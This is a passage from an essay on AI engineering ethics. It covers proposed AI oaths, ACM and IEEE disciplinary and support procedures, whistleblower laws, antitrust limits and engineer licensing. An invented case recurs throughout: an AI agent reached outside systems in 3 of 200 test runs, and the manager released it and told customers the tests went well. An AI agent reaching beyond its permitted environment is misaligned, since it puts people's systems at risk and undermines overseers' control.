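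Drafters also have to choose between banning particular acts and describing a good character. An engineer who has sworn Siafakas's oath would have to refuse a job on autonomous weapons. Under the Oxford Oath, she would have promised humility, restraint and worthy motives, and could probably take the job or refuse it without breaking her word. Drake has a reason for leaving such cases open. In *Oxford University Theologians Featured in EL PAÍS*, from Oxford's Faculty of Theology and Religion, he observes that autonomous weapons could save lives in a just war and do devastating damage in an unjust one, and that people almost never agree on which wars are just.

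But a ban doesn't necessarily deter people from signing. D'Agostino (2022) reports in *Do scientists need an AI Hippocratic oath?*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that 274 organisations and 3,806 individuals had signed a pledge against letting machines decide to kill people. That is far more than the 97 who signed the Oxford letter, but the comparison is rough because the weapons pledge had been open for years and many of its signers would never have worked on such weapons.

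Bans can also prohibit useful work by accident. Scientists who take Siafakas's oath swear never to use "data poisoning", which means corrupting the data that a model learns from, but security researchers do this deliberately to test their defences. Engineers who take Suskind's oath promise not to create tools that people cannot oversee, control or reverse. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, can't get the copies back, so her clause seems to forbid releasing any open-weight model, however harmless. She may not have intended this.

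Some of the other promises are impossible to keep. Weaver's oath requires developers to understand how their work functions "in all ways" and be able to explain any output, which nobody who trains a large neural network can do. D'Agostino made a similar complaint about an early draft of the European Union's AI Act, which would have required people to "fully understand" a high-risk system's capabilities and limits. Etzioni has engineers swear that "My AI will prevent harm whenever it can", which is a promise about how a machine will behave once other people are using it. The Barcelona students promise to benefit humanity and to prevent harm, both "at all costs", but many projects would make them choose between the two.

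Doctors who take Lasagna's version of the Hippocratic Oath promise not to be ashamed to say "I know not". Suskind quotes this line when describing the medical oath, but neither she nor Etzioni kept it in the version for AI. The promise would suit engineers better than one to understand everything, since they can always admit what they don't know.

### Who hears the promise, and who can act on it

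Etzioni wanted universities to require the oath before graduation, according to VentureBeat's *For the sake of us all, AI practitioners need a Hippocratic oath* (2018). But Weaver points out that people don't have to graduate from any particular school to become AI developers, so a graduation oath would miss many of them. He proposes that companies, universities and government agencies require it of new employees. The oath would be legally binding between a company and its employee if the company put it in the employee handbook and the employment contract made the handbook's terms a condition of the job.

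This is the most practical plan for giving an AI oath legal force under existing law, but only the employer could enforce the oath, even though it should matter most when the employer is pressing for something dangerous. The company could discipline an engineer for careless work, but a member of the public harmed by a reckless release couldn't rely on a contract between the company and its staff. A drafter who follows Weaver should at least add a promise by the company not to punish anyone for keeping the oath.

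Research funders could also administer an oath. D'Agostino describes a suggestion that funders require researchers to sign a statement on trustworthy AI before receiving any money. This would reach university laboratories but have little effect on companies that pay for their own research.

Siafakas wants scientists to know that they could lose the right to work in AI if they break their oath, and he suggests an international treaty enforced by a world court. That penalty would need a licensing system like the one Sharma proposes. Drake relies on other signers, who could question a colleague whose actions seem to contradict the promise. But an engineer usually can't tell people at another company why she approved a release, so signers there may not know enough to question her decision.

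### Rewriting "I will do no harm"

Smith wanted coders to promise to "do no harm", and Suskind and Siafakas both start from the same idea. Suppose a company has trained a model that finds security flaws in software better than most specialists. Hospital staff could use it to fix flaws in their own systems, but a criminal could use it to find the same flaws and break in. The company plans to sell access to the public next week, and an engineer who has sworn to do no harm must decide whether to approve the release.

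If the oath requires her to avoid contributing to any harm, she can't approve the release, because some of the customers will be criminals. But criminals use email too, so by that standard she could approve hardly anything. Refusing may also do harm, by leaving hospitals open to attackers who have other tools. If the oath covers only harm that she intends, she can approve the release without considering how criminals might use it.

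She might interpret the promise as a duty to do more good than harm. If she expects the release to prevent 500 break-ins in its first year and cause 400, she should approve it. If it would actually cause 600, she should refuse, but nobody can forecast break-ins that precisely. Her manager can easily produce a forecast that favours the release, and both of them can sincerely claim to be keeping the oath.

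The drafter can start by naming the act the engineer controls, which is approving a release. The pledge "I will not approve the release of a model that helps people break into computer systems" is definite but too broad. It would keep the model from hospitals as well as attackers, and it would rule out almost every good programming model, since they all give attackers some help.

The clause therefore needs to specify how capable a model must be before the rule applies and who may have it first. It should also put the burden of proof on the company, so that nobody can avoid the rule by not testing. A version that does this might read:

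> I will not approve a model's release to the public until hospitals and other essential services have had it for 90 days and my company can cut off anyone who misuses it. These conditions do not apply if outside testers have tried and failed to use the model to break into well-maintained computer systems. If someone overrules me, I will object in writing to my company's board.

Under the clause, the engineer must refuse to approve next week's release, but she can support giving the model to hospitals, water companies and similar users immediately. After 90 days, the clause allows her to approve the public release if the company can close an abuser's account, but doesn't require her to if the hospitals report that they need more time.

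This answer lengthens the promise from five words to sixty, and few people could recite it from memory. It also covers only one danger, so the drafter would need another clause for models that could help someone make a biological weapon, and more clauses for other dangers. The 90 days are a guess. Security specialists might prefer 30 or 180, and the right number will change as models get better at finding flaws and defenders get faster at fixing them, which makes it poorly suited to an oath that people keep for life.

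The new clause also requires engineers to take a side in the debate over open models, whereas almost anyone could accept the old one. It forbids publishing the weights of any model that can break into well-maintained systems, because a company can't cut off someone who has downloaded the weights. Engineers who think open models help defenders more than attackers would refuse to swear it. They may be right about some models, but the clause makes no exception for those.

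Sometimes following the clause will be the wrong choice. Suppose a rival releases an equally capable model on day 20. Attackers can now use the rival's model, so the engineer's company protects hardly anyone by keeping its own from small businesses for another 70 days. The drafter could add an exception for models that are no more capable than one already on sale. But the first company to ignore the rule would free every other company from it, so each would have a reason to hope that another company ignored it first.

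A sensible compromise is to leave the details out of the oath. The engineer could promise not to approve any release that breaks her profession's published safety rules, and to object in writing if someone overrules her. The sixty-word clause would go into those rules, where a committee could change the 90 days without anyone having to swear the oath again. She could remember the promise, but she could use it to decide about a release only if a professional body had written the rules and kept them up to date.

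### What medicine has that AI lacks

Doctors already have such bodies, and Brent Mittelstadt, a data ethicist at Oxford, thinks this explains much of the difference between the two fields. By 2019 at least 84 groups had published ethical principles for AI, many of them much like those of medical ethics. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), Mittelstadt argues that these principles are unlikely to work as well as they have in medicine, because AI development lacks four things that support them there. He was writing about principles and codes, but his argument applies at least as strongly to oaths, which are usually shorter and vaguer.

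Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have fiduciary duties, which legally require them to put the patient's interests first. AI developers, like Chiodo's mathematicians, have no patient, and Mittelstadt thinks ethical decisions therefore become a competition between the company, its customers and the people whose lives the system affects. An oath could help a little, because engineers who swore to put the public first would share an aim and know that their colleagues shared it. But it wouldn't bring the company's interests closer to the public's, or give members of the public a legal claim on the engineer.

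Medicine has a long history of working out what a good doctor does, often after terrible failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. The American Medical Association's code, first written in 1847, is now very detailed. AI developers have no comparable record, and they may never learn what their design choices did to people.

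Siafakas would reply that every tradition has to start somewhere. He thinks the earlier oaths for scientists failed because they came after nuclear weapons, too late to stop the arms race, whereas AI scientists can still swear theirs before the worst dangers arrive. An early oath could begin a tradition, but doctors got their detailed rules by studying particular failures and changing what they required of one another. AI engineers can start doing the same without an oath. They have had failures of their own to study since Mittelstadt wrote, including the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

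An oath could do least about the lack of proven ways to turn principles into practice. According to Mittelstadt, doctors rarely appeal directly to high-level principles when treating patients. They follow hospital policies and precedents, which ethics committees and professional boards have developed and revised over many years. He also argues that agreement on a principle doesn't carry over to the rules derived from it, so each rule needs its own justification. For example, almost every engineer would agree to do no harm, but that gives them no reason to accept 90 days rather than 30 in the rewritten clause.

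A negligent doctor can face a malpractice claim or lose her licence, while AI developers face few comparable penalties. An oath alone can't create them. Mittelstadt worries that companies lose nothing by making commitments without penalties, and that such commitments make them look trustworthy and give politicians an excuse not to regulate. He would start by licensing developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police, and would focus more on the ethics of companies than of individual engineers. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), in *Expert Comment*, argue that the public should demand more than promises of economic growth from firms that warn of their own technology's existential risks.

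### The defenders' replies

Defenders of oaths accept much of this. Valerie Pasquarella, an environmental scientist who was also a visiting researcher at Google, told D'Agostino that AI researchers need no licence and may never meet the people their work affects most. She wanted an oath for that reason, since it would at least make the community's standards explicit, but admitted that it would be "challenging to implement". Siafakas concedes that personal responsibility is not enough and that the Hippocratic oath did not prevent the Nazi experiments or Tuskegee. He wants ethics committees and regulators as well. Drake likewise sees his oath as an addition to laws such as the EU's AI Act.

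Weaver makes the bolder claim that even if the considerations in his oath exist only in developers' minds and not in law, "frequently that is a more effective place for them to be." He has a point, since engineers make many small decisions that no regulator will see. But his oath, like the scientists' pledges, works only for people who mean it.

The sceptics D'Agostino interviewed thought an oath would distract from better remedies. John Nosta, an adviser to Google on health, called it more of a "feel good" tactic than a practical solution. He pointed out that people control fire with laws and insurance, and said they could learn from that. Daniel Roy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, found the analogy with medicine "too impoverished" to guide AI research and preferred to rely on the many people who already work on these problems full time.

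Nosta's objection is sound against an oath meant to replace laws, but none of the main defenders proposes one. It is harder to answer the concern that an oath could make laws less likely, which Mittelstadt fears of voluntary commitments in general. Smith, at least, asked for an oath and new laws in the same speech. A drafter can reduce the risk by including a promise to give regulators honest evidence, which would help them and make the oath harder to use as an excuse for not passing laws.

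Defenders also disagree about how many oaths there should be. Spiros Margaris, a venture capitalist, told D'Agostino that nobody could define the ultimate oath and that people should be free to write as many as they like. Siafakas wanted a single universal one. Margaris's approach is a good way to find better wording, and the six existing texts would benefit from more competition. But if an oath is meant to assure engineers that their colleagues will refuse the same orders, as Luegenbiehl and Davis think a code should, Siafakas is right. An engineer who refuses to approve a release gets little support from colleagues who have sworn to be humble, inventive or kind but have not promised to refuse too.

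## Enforcing a code and backing those who follow it

If an engineer refuses to approve a release and her colleagues won't join her, she might turn to her professional society, which could discipline the manager who overruled her or support her if the company fired her. The ACM and the IEEE both have procedures for disciplining members, but they seem to use them mostly for misconduct in research publishing, at conferences and in their own business. The IEEE also supported engineers against their employers until 1998. New laws protect some AI engineers who report dangers, but they leave out many of the dangers that engineers should report under the codes.

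### Taking a complaint to the ACM

Suppose the manager in the invented case belongs to the ACM. He knew the AI agent had reached outside systems in 3 of 200 test runs, but he released it unchanged and told customers the tests had gone well. The engineer wants the ACM to discipline him. The steps below follow the ACM's enforcement procedures as they stood in August 2022. The ethics committee updated them in March 2024, according to Wolf, and at least the later stages have changed.

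The complainant fills in a form, usually within 180 days of the violation, naming the principles the member broke and describing the facts. The procedures let individuals complain about "other Members", so it isn't quite clear whether the complainant must also be a member. The chair of the ethics committee can also open a case without a complaint, for example after reading about a reckless release in the news.

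The chair then decides whether to pursue the complaint, and can drop it if it contains too few facts or seems to be in bad faith. The chair and the ACM's chief executive can also decline or postpone a case if another organisation has "a more substantial interest" in it, or if it is already the subject of a lawsuit or government investigation. The "more substantial interest" rule could easily end the engineer's complaint, since her employer has a more obvious interest in its own product than the ACM does. The ACM could wait for the company to deal with the matter internally, even though she complained because the company had failed to do so.

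If the case goes ahead, the ACM can offer the manager a way to put things right. If he accepts, the matter ends confidentially. Otherwise the ACM opens an inquiry, which it tries to finish within six months. Investigators can interview both sides, read documents and consult experts. But a private society can't force a company to hand over its test logs, so the evidence would have to come from the engineer, who may have signed a contract to keep it secret.

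In 2022 the chair decided whether a member had broken the ACM's code and recommended a penalty. Wolf reports that by mid-2024 subcommittees of the ethics committee were investigating and deciding complaints. Penalties range from a letter of admonishment to expulsion, and include suspension and bans on attending conferences or publishing with the ACM.

Under the 2022 procedures, a manager who rejected a penalty got a hearing before the ACM's Council or, if both sides preferred, three of its members chosen at random. The Council had to find it more likely than not that he had broken the code, and three-quarters of all its members had to agree. Today a sanctioned manager has 30 days to appeal to an Appeals Committee and must present new material or other information that might change the decision. The committee tries to rule within 60 days, and its decision is final. Only people whom the ACM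 has sanctioned can appeal, so an engineer who files a complaint can't challenge a decision to drop it.

The ACM may announce the Council's decision to its members but otherwise tries to keep the process confidential. It expects the same of the complainant and may treat a breach as a violation of the code. Filing a complaint could therefore make it harder for an engineer to warn the public about the case later, so she may want to consider which to do first.

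The ACM records penalties in a database that its officials check before they let someone attend a conference, join a committee or publish a paper. Communications of the ACM's *Disclosure Committee Report* (2023) counts nearly 400,000 checks in just under a year, none of which caught anyone attempting an activity the ACM had barred them from. This suggests that people obey the bans. But an AI company that is about to hire someone has no access to the database.

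In 2023 the ACM considered telling more people about serious cases, including the offender's employer and leaders of the relevant research community. A law firm that reviewed the draft policy warned that "the risk of a defamation claim is significant". The ACM had already spent more than $125,000 on legal and investigative fees in the second half of 2022. A dispute over whether a frontier model was safe to release would probably cost much more than a plagiarism case, and the other side could afford better lawyers.

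### What the ACM's cases are about

| Rules allegedly broken | New complaints | Complaints investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Code of ethics | 5–10 a year, 2018 to early 2023 | 2–5 a year |
| Policy against harassment | 10–15 a year, 2018 to early 2023 | 5–10 a year |
| Publications policies | 82 in the 2025 fiscal year | 76 |

The first two rows come from Communications of the ACM. Its figures for the first row are inconsistent, with 2 to 5 investigable complaints a year in the text but 5 to 10 investigations in a table. Newer figures are hard to find. Wolf's annual report for the year to June 2024 gives no case numbers and mentions only "dozens of meetings" about complaints.

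The ACM doesn't publish how many cases concern public safety. Its one example of a violation investigated under the code is a conflict of interest at another organisation's event. Even if every complaint under the code had been about public safety, that would be at most about ten a year, or one for every 10,000 members. This number may understate how often members endanger people, because many members may not know that they can complain, or may see little point in getting a colleague banned from conferences.

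Plagiarism and related offences give the ACM far more work. Its *Ethics and Plagiarism Update* reports 82 publishing complaints in the 2025 fiscal year, of which 62 were about authorship, including plagiarism, and 14 were about peer review. Only two were in the category that includes harassment, because most harassment complaints go to the ethics committee. Of the publishing complaints received since 2017, the ACM has resolved 183 and found a violation in 115 of those.

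Some of the penalties were severe. The ACM barred one person for 25 years for adding citations to other people's papers, in a scheme that affected more than 100 papers. In another case, students used AI tools to write a list of references and didn't check that the works existed. Their professor admitted failing to oversee the work, and the ACM barred the professor from its publications and events for a year. That case concerned the use of AI to write references rather than the engineering of AI systems.

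This contrast reflects the ACM's power more than its priorities. In a plagiarism case, the ACM can compare the paper with the original and deny the offender the chance to publish. When a company releases an unsafe AI agent, the ACM has neither the evidence nor control over the responsible manager's career. Enforcement for AI engineers requires both evidence and power over the offender. A conference could supply both for published research, but for products, a professional society would need companies to agree in advance to open their records and to take its findings seriously when hiring.

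The ACM code would also need to reach more people, since many AI engineers have never joined the ACM. Wolf lists a $5,000 project, still under way in mid-2024, on whether the code could apply to non-members.

### The IEEE's procedure since 2021

The IEEE's revised procedure took effect on 1 April 2021. The Institute's *IEEE Revises Reporting Process for Professional Ethics Violations* (2021) describes a single place where people can report misconduct by phone or online, anonymously if they prefer. The IEEE also extended the time limit from two years to five and set up a Conduct Review Committee to handle the reports. Five years suits AI better than the ACM's 180 days, because people may take a long time to discover that someone hid a bad test result.

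Under the bylaws in IEEE (2022), anyone can complain about a member, or about a non-member taking part in an IEEE activity. If the ethics committee decides to act against a member, the IEEE's president appoints a hearing board with the agreement of the Board of Directors. The accused member can present evidence and answer the evidence against them. Two-thirds of the hearing board must find that the member materially violated the code or other IEEE rules, or seriously harmed the IEEE. The directors then vote on the finding and the penalty, which also require a two-thirds vote. They can reduce the recommended penalty but not increase it.

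| | ACM | IEEE |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | Usually 180 days | Five years, or longer if nobody could have discovered the misconduct sooner |
| Penalties | Admonishment, bans from ACM activities, suspension, expulsion | Censure, loss of senior grade, suspension, expulsion |
| Appeal | Within 30 days, by the person penalised | None once the decision is final |
| What the complainant learns | The decision | Not the outcome |
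| What other members learn | Sometimes the result | Whatever the directors choose to announce |

The IEEE's *What to Know Before Submitting a Report* explains that confidentiality prevents the organization from telling the person who made a report what the outcome was or why. This protects people who are falsely accused, but it also means that members can't learn from past cases what the code requires. The NSPE's review board avoids the problem by publishing opinions on hypothetical cases, and the IEEE could publish anonymous summaries of real ones, as the ACM does for plagiarism.

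### Why the IEEE won't hear complaints about employers

The IEEE does not accept reports about members' employers through its reporting line. In its FAQ, it advises members who want help with an employer to "seek their own counsel or consult their employers". It also declines to review "potential, hypothetical, or future issues" and asks for seven to ten business days to look at a new report.

If the engineer in the invented case used the line before the release, her report would fail on every count, because it concerns her employer, the harm hasn't happened yet, and she has only two days. Naming her manager after the release would help little, even if he belongs to the IEEE. The alleged conduct must be clearly connected to the IEEE's own policies, operations or interests, and the IEEE warns that membership alone isn't grounds for reviewing a case.

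IEEE members promise to hold the public's safety paramount, but the IEEE won't investigate most of the settings where they could break that promise. Although a material violation of the code is grounds for expulsion, in practice a member who hides a danger from customers probably doesn't risk the formal penalty that a member who plagiarises a conference paper does. An engineer can still cite the duty to her manager, but a manager who checks the IEEE's rules will find that he faces no penalty from the IEEE.

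The exclusion seems to be fairly new. IEEE's *Ethics Reporting Line FAQ* (2021) listed "Environmental, Health & Safety" as a reportable subject and did not mention employers. The current list has more than thirty subjects, from conference finance to electioneering. It still includes serious violations of the code, but none of the subjects is about safety. The change may be smaller than it looks, because the 2021 line also accepted reports only about members, staff and people taking part in IEEE activities.

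A fired engineer can also ask the IEEE for support under Bylaw I-110.10, which, at least in the 2022 edition, covers engineers whose livelihood is at risk because they followed the code. The bylaw expressly includes requests "containing allegations against persons not members of IEEE or against employers", which go to the ethics committee. The directors can then publish findings in the engineer's favour or submit a legal argument in her court case as a friend of the court, meaning an outsider to the case. She should ask for this support instead of reporting misconduct through the reporting line. The IEEE can refuse her request, because the bylaw uses the word "may".

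### When the IEEE backed its engineers

The IEEE granted such requests for about twenty years. Most of what follows comes from Walter Elden, a retired engineer who served on the IEEE's Member Conduct Committee from 1996 to 1998 and has campaigned since then to restore the support. His account appears in IEEE Spectrum's *IEEE Ethics* and, at greater length, in *Challenges IEEE Faced Supporting Ethical Behavior and Professionalism* on ETHW, a website about the history of engineering.

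In 1972, three engineers at San Francisco's BART rail system found safety problems in the design of its automatic train control. They told their supervisor, got no results and went to upper management. BART fired them, and they sued. An IEEE committee led by Stephen Unger investigated the case and urged the IEEE to intervene, which it did in early 1975 with a friend-of-the-court brief.

American employers can generally fire people for any reason the law doesn't forbid, so the IEEE had to argue for an exception. It said an engineer's employment includes an implied agreement that she will practise ethically, in line with the profession's code. It argued that an employer who fires her for doing so violates public policy, and that she should be able to recover damages. This would have let an engineer rely on her duty to the public in court, even though her employer had never signed the code.

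The case was settled out of court, so no judge ruled on the argument, and engineers today cannot rely on the case as precedent. Elden credits the brief with bringing about the settlement. It may well have helped, but companies and public agencies settle lawsuits for many reasons.

Virginia Edgerton worked on computer systems in New York City. She saw that a new police dispatch system would degrade the city's 911 emergency system, tried to get the problem fixed and lost her job. In 1978 the IEEE agreed to support her. The same year it set up the Member Conduct Committee, which could discipline members who broke its code and was responsible for helping those who got into trouble for following it.

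Salvador Castro found a design defect in one of his company's infant incubators. The company refused to fix it and fired him. He called the IEEE's ethics hotline, where volunteers handled questions in their own fields. Mal Benjamin, a medical engineer, met him and judged that his request had merit. The ethics committee and the Member Conduct Committee agreed, and the Board of Directors voted to support him and to enter his case when it reached the courts. IEEE Spectrum places this about ten years after Edgerton's case but also dates the hotline to the mid-1990s, so the mid-1990s is more likely.

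The IEEE gave all these engineers its award for service in the public interest. Elden's article doesn't mention any of them getting their jobs back. Benjamin's assessment may have been the most useful thing the IEEE gave Castro, because a judge or a journalist can't easily tell whether an incubator is dangerous, and will tend to trust a large company over one dismissed employee.

AI engineers need the same help at least as much. A panel of specialists in testing AI agents could read the three logs in the invented case and tell within a day or so whether the engineer has found a real danger. But she would have to show them confidential logs, and the company would probably object. Castro's adviser had an easier job, because anyone who buys an incubator can see a defect in it.

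### Why the support ended

In 1998 Martha Sloan, a former IEEE president who chaired the Member Conduct Committee, proposed a service that would give advice, hear cases and mediate between engineers and employers. The board never approved it. Later that year the IEEE ended all its ethics support, including the hotline, which volunteers had run at no cost to the organisation. A planned fund to help members in disputes with employers was never created.

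Elden blames managers and other members with business interests who held leading positions in the IEEE. He recalls that a former IEEE president, who was a senior industry executive, told the committee to stay out of ethical disputes between engineers and their employers. According to ETHW, several committee members who had actively supported engineers also lost their places. Elden's account is one participant's memory of an argument he lost, and the IEEE does not seem to have published its own explanation.

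The former president's view has some merit. The IEEE's members include both managers and the engineers they dismiss, so backing an engineer would often mean siding with one member against another. Its constitution forbids it to bargain collectively over wages, benefits and working conditions. Elden reports that the ethics committee's manual also restricts it from taking part in conflicts between employees and employers, and that this restriction comes right after a sentence about collective bargaining. The IEEE may therefore have worried about becoming a union.

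Elden argues that the restriction is void because a committee's manual can't override the bylaws, and the bylaw on support expressly mentions employers. He seems to be right about the text, but the directors could drop the restriction and still refuse every request.

The IEEE may also have feared backing an engineer who turned out to be wrong. If it had publicly supported the engineer in the invented case and the logs then showed three blocked connections, its next brief would have been less persuasive. That risk is a good reason to check the evidence before supporting an engineer, as Benjamin did for Castro, rather than to end the checks along with the support.

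The IEEE now emphasizes education more. IEEE's *Member Conduct Committee* attributes most ethical failures to ignorance of professional duties or to "institutional pressures that engineers are not always prepared to resist". Training can teach engineers their duties and may prepare them for the pressure, but it won't replace their income if they resist and their company fires them.

### What the law protects

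| Law | Status in December 2026 | Whom it protects | What they can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Employees of frontier AI developers whose work covers critical safety risks | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act |
| EU whistleblower directive | Has applied to the AI Act since 2 August 2026 | Workers, including contractors and former employees | Breaches of the AI Act |
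| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | A bill, introduced in May 2025 | AI workers throughout the country, if it passes | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger |

SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing these employees for making a report, and from using contracts to keep them quiet. The employees can report to the state's attorney general, to a federal authority, or to certain people inside the company. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report, which is more than the IEEE offers. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

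The engineer in the invented case would have trouble meeting that definition. Three unexplained connections are worrying, but they don't by themselves suggest 50 deaths. She might do better by showing that her employer broke the act, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If her employer promised secure test environments in its framework and her manager ignored a leak, she could report the broken promise. California also has an older, broader law protecting employees who report suspected crimes and other violations, and it might cover a report that an agent entered someone else's computers without permission.

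The EU directive protects a wider range of people who report. A contractor who tested the agent for three months has the same protection as a permanent employee if she reasonably believed her information was true. She can report inside the company or directly to an authority, and the European Commission's AI Office runs a confidential channel for this. She can usually go public only if the authorities have failed to act, if the danger is imminent, or if reporting to them would be risky or pointless. But she has to report a breach of the AI Act, and a model can be dangerous without breaching it.

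The proposed American act would fill some of this gap by letting engineers report a company's failure to respond to a serious danger, even if the company had broken no other law. It would also protect people in states without a law like California's. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The codes do not specify the "appropriate authority" for a dangerous AI model, but these laws partly do. In California it is now the attorney general, and in the EU it can be the AI Office. Neither SB 53 nor the directive treats a professional society as an authority. An engineer who attached confidential test logs to an ACM complaint could therefore lose protection she would have had if she had sent them to the attorney general. A society that wants members to report dangers should warn them of this on its complaint form.

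The law also protects engineers least in ordinary cases. The ACM tells members to report signs of any harm, including harm that is legal and affects few people. An engineer who reports that a chatbot is making lonely users more isolated has followed the code, but probably none of these laws would protect her job. A professional society with a fund or a panel of experts could do the most good in cases like hers.

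From 2027, California's attorney general must publish an anonymized yearly summary of the reports received under SB 53. It could be the first regular public count of the dangers that AI engineers report.

### What a society can forbid its members to do

A professional society might try to prevent disputes of this kind by forbidding its members to do dangerous work. Antitrust law, which prohibits agreements that restrain competition, limits how far a society can go. In the 1970s the NSPE's code banned competitive bidding, so engineers could not compete for jobs on price. The US government challenged the ban under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute. The society replied that engineers who competed on price would cut corners and endanger the public.

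In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), by the society's own account, the Supreme Court held that a professional association can't restrict competition on the theory that competition itself is bad for the public. The society deleted its ban on competitive bidding. In 1993 it also settled Federal Trade Commission charges that it had restricted truthful advertising, and removed further provisions from its code.

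The case complicates Luegenbiehl and Davis's view that a code works like a rule against undercutting. The NSPE's ban was almost literally such a rule, and the NSPE also believed that it protected the public. A society that forbids its members to train certain models can't assume that a good motive will keep the rule from being struck down.

But the Court left room for professional ethical standards that regulate competition without suppressing it. The case also concerned a ban on price competition, not on a type of work. How a court would treat the rules below is therefore a matter of judgement.

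| Possible rule for AI engineers | Effect on competition | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Report test results honestly | Helps customers compare products | Low |
| Don't approve a model that fails a published safety test | Companies can still compete to pass it first | Fairly low, if the test is fair to all of them |
| Wait 90 days before any public release | Delays every company's products | Higher |
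| Refuse to train models above a certain size | Keeps some products off the market | Highest |

The oath's draft model-release clause includes a 90-day delay, which would fall in the third row if a society imposed it on engineers at every company. The delay would look worse if executives from competing companies had written it, since they could be using safety as an excuse to slow down a rival. The society could reduce the risk by tying the delay to evidence of danger and letting outsiders help set its length.

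Most AI engineers are employees, whereas many of the NSPE's members sold their services to clients. American law gives workers more freedom to act together than it gives businesses, so a union could probably bargain for a right to refuse dangerous work. The IEEE's constitution bars it from bargaining over working conditions, and a professional society that wanted to bargain collectively would have to become a different sort of organisation.

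The 1978 decision doesn't stop an engineer from refusing on her own to build a certain kind of model, or a society from arguing in public that nobody should build it. The Court objected to competitors making the rule privately among themselves. It thought the safety concerns of the society in that case should be addressed through lawful standards and regulation, so a society that wants to ban a type of AI work would do better to ask a legislature.

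## Licensing software and AI engineers

A legislature could also require AI engineers to hold a licence. Wyoming became the first American state to license engineers in 1907, after its state engineer found that lawyers and notaries had been signing inaccurate maps as "engineers". According to Geo-Strata, a magazine for geotechnical engineers, Texas followed in 1937, after a badly designed gas heating system exploded in a school and killed more than 300 students and teachers. Software errors have also killed people, but very few professional software developers have a licence.

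### How an engineer gets a licence, and how she can lose it

*Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (Knight and Leveson, 2002) describes the usual route to an engineering licence in the United States. An engineer earns a four-year degree from an accredited programme and passes an exam on the fundamentals of engineering, usually in the last year. She then works for four years, passes a second exam on professional practice and gets recommendations from licensed engineers. The details vary by state.

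Many AI engineers would have to wait longer for a license because they studied mathematics or physics rather than engineering. NCEES (2025), the national council of licensing boards, recommends that boards that have to consider such applicants require eight years of experience instead of four. Some boards accept people with no degree after 20 years of experience.

A licensed engineer puts her seal on designs before they go to a public agency for approval. Hundreds of people may have worked on a design, but only the person who authorises it needs a licence. She must have been in responsible charge of the work, and states define this differently. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Responsible Charge*, she has to make the engineering decisions herself or review and approve them. The Alabama Administrative Code requires "direct control, personal supervision of, and legal responsibility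 for" the work. Until May 2024, engineers in North Carolina could take responsible charge only of work by employees, according to North Carolina Construction News' *Law*.

Most states license people simply as engineers, without naming a branch. A bridge designer may therefore design a chemical plant if she judges herself competent, but the state licensing board can punish her if she isn't. In North Carolina, penalties include restricting the kind of work an engineer does, sending her back to study or making her retake an exam, according to ethics training from the state's transport department (NCDOT, 2026). If a licensed engineer's judgment is overruled and the public is in danger, North Carolina also requires her to act and to notify her employer, the client, others affected and the regulators. The NSPE's code contains much the same duty, but in North Carolina it is a state rule, so an engineer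 who stays silent can lose her licence.

### The industrial exemption

Nearly every state lets engineers who work for companies practise without a licence, and federal employees are also exempt. *Licensing professional software engineers* (Laplante, 2014) notes that many of these industrial exemptions cover manufacturers and telecommunications utilities. Knight and Leveson found that about 40% of civil engineers had a licence in 2001, compared with 10% of electrical engineers. Civil engineers often submit designs to public agencies, while electrical engineers mostly design products for their employers.

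Defenders of the exemption usually argue that a company is liable for its products and so has good reason to check its engineers' work. This argument is fairly convincing for a phone charger, since a customer whose house burns down can sue the manufacturer. It is less convincing for a frontier AI model, which could harm people who have never dealt with the company and do more damage than the company could pay for.

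The exemption also means that a state could declare AI engineering a branch of engineering and change very little. A consultant who tested a model for a fee might need a licence, but the employees who trained it would not. A licensing law for AI would have to narrow the exemption to cover those employees.

### Texas asks for help, and the ACM refuses

In 1998, Texas became the first state to license software engineers, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). There was no software exam, so people could qualify on experience alone until 2006. The Texas board asked the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society to help define what an exam should test. The two societies had been working together since 1993 to make software engineering a profession, an effort that also produced their joint code of ethics.

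*ACM's Position on the Licensing of Software Engineers* (White and Simons, 2002), by the ACM's chief executive and a former president, describes what followed. In May 1999 the ACM's Council said it opposed licensing software engineers "at this time", because it thought licensing was premature and wouldn't make software more reliable. A year later the Council decided that the joint committee was spending too much effort on the Texas request. In June 2000 it called the committee's work towards licensing "misguided" and withdrew from the committee.

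White and Simons gave two main reasons against licensing. The law allowed software engineers to be licensed only as professional engineers, which meant studying fluid mechanics and thermodynamics at the expense of more relevant subjects. The public would also take a licence as an assurance that its holder could consistently produce dependable software, and the Council thought nobody knew enough to give that assurance. Legislators and licensing boards could have fixed the first problem by changing the exam. The second was more serious, and it applies more strongly to AI, since even the best engineers can't guarantee how a frontier model will behave.

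### Knight and Leveson's case

Knight and Leveson chaired one of the ACM's task forces on licensing software engineers. Their group met licensing officials, safety regulators and supporters of licensing, and unanimously advised against it. They recognised that software was taking over systems on which lives depended, and that most customers can't tell a competent engineer from an incompetent one. A licence could let the public identify qualified people and let a board stop negligent ones, but Knight and Leveson doubted that the existing licence would do either for software.

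Some of their objections have weakened since 2002.

| Objection in 2002 | Situation now |
|---|---|
| The fundamentals exam covered subjects software engineers don't need | NCEES has a version for electrical and computer engineering, but none for software |
| The task force knew of no accredited software engineering degrees in the US | There were about 20 by 2013 |
| Exams took about three years to update | AI methods change faster than software methods did |
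| A multiple-choice exam couldn't measure skill in safety-critical work | NCEES later wrote a software exam, but few people took it |
| Most people who write safety-critical software work for companies and would be exempt | Still true |

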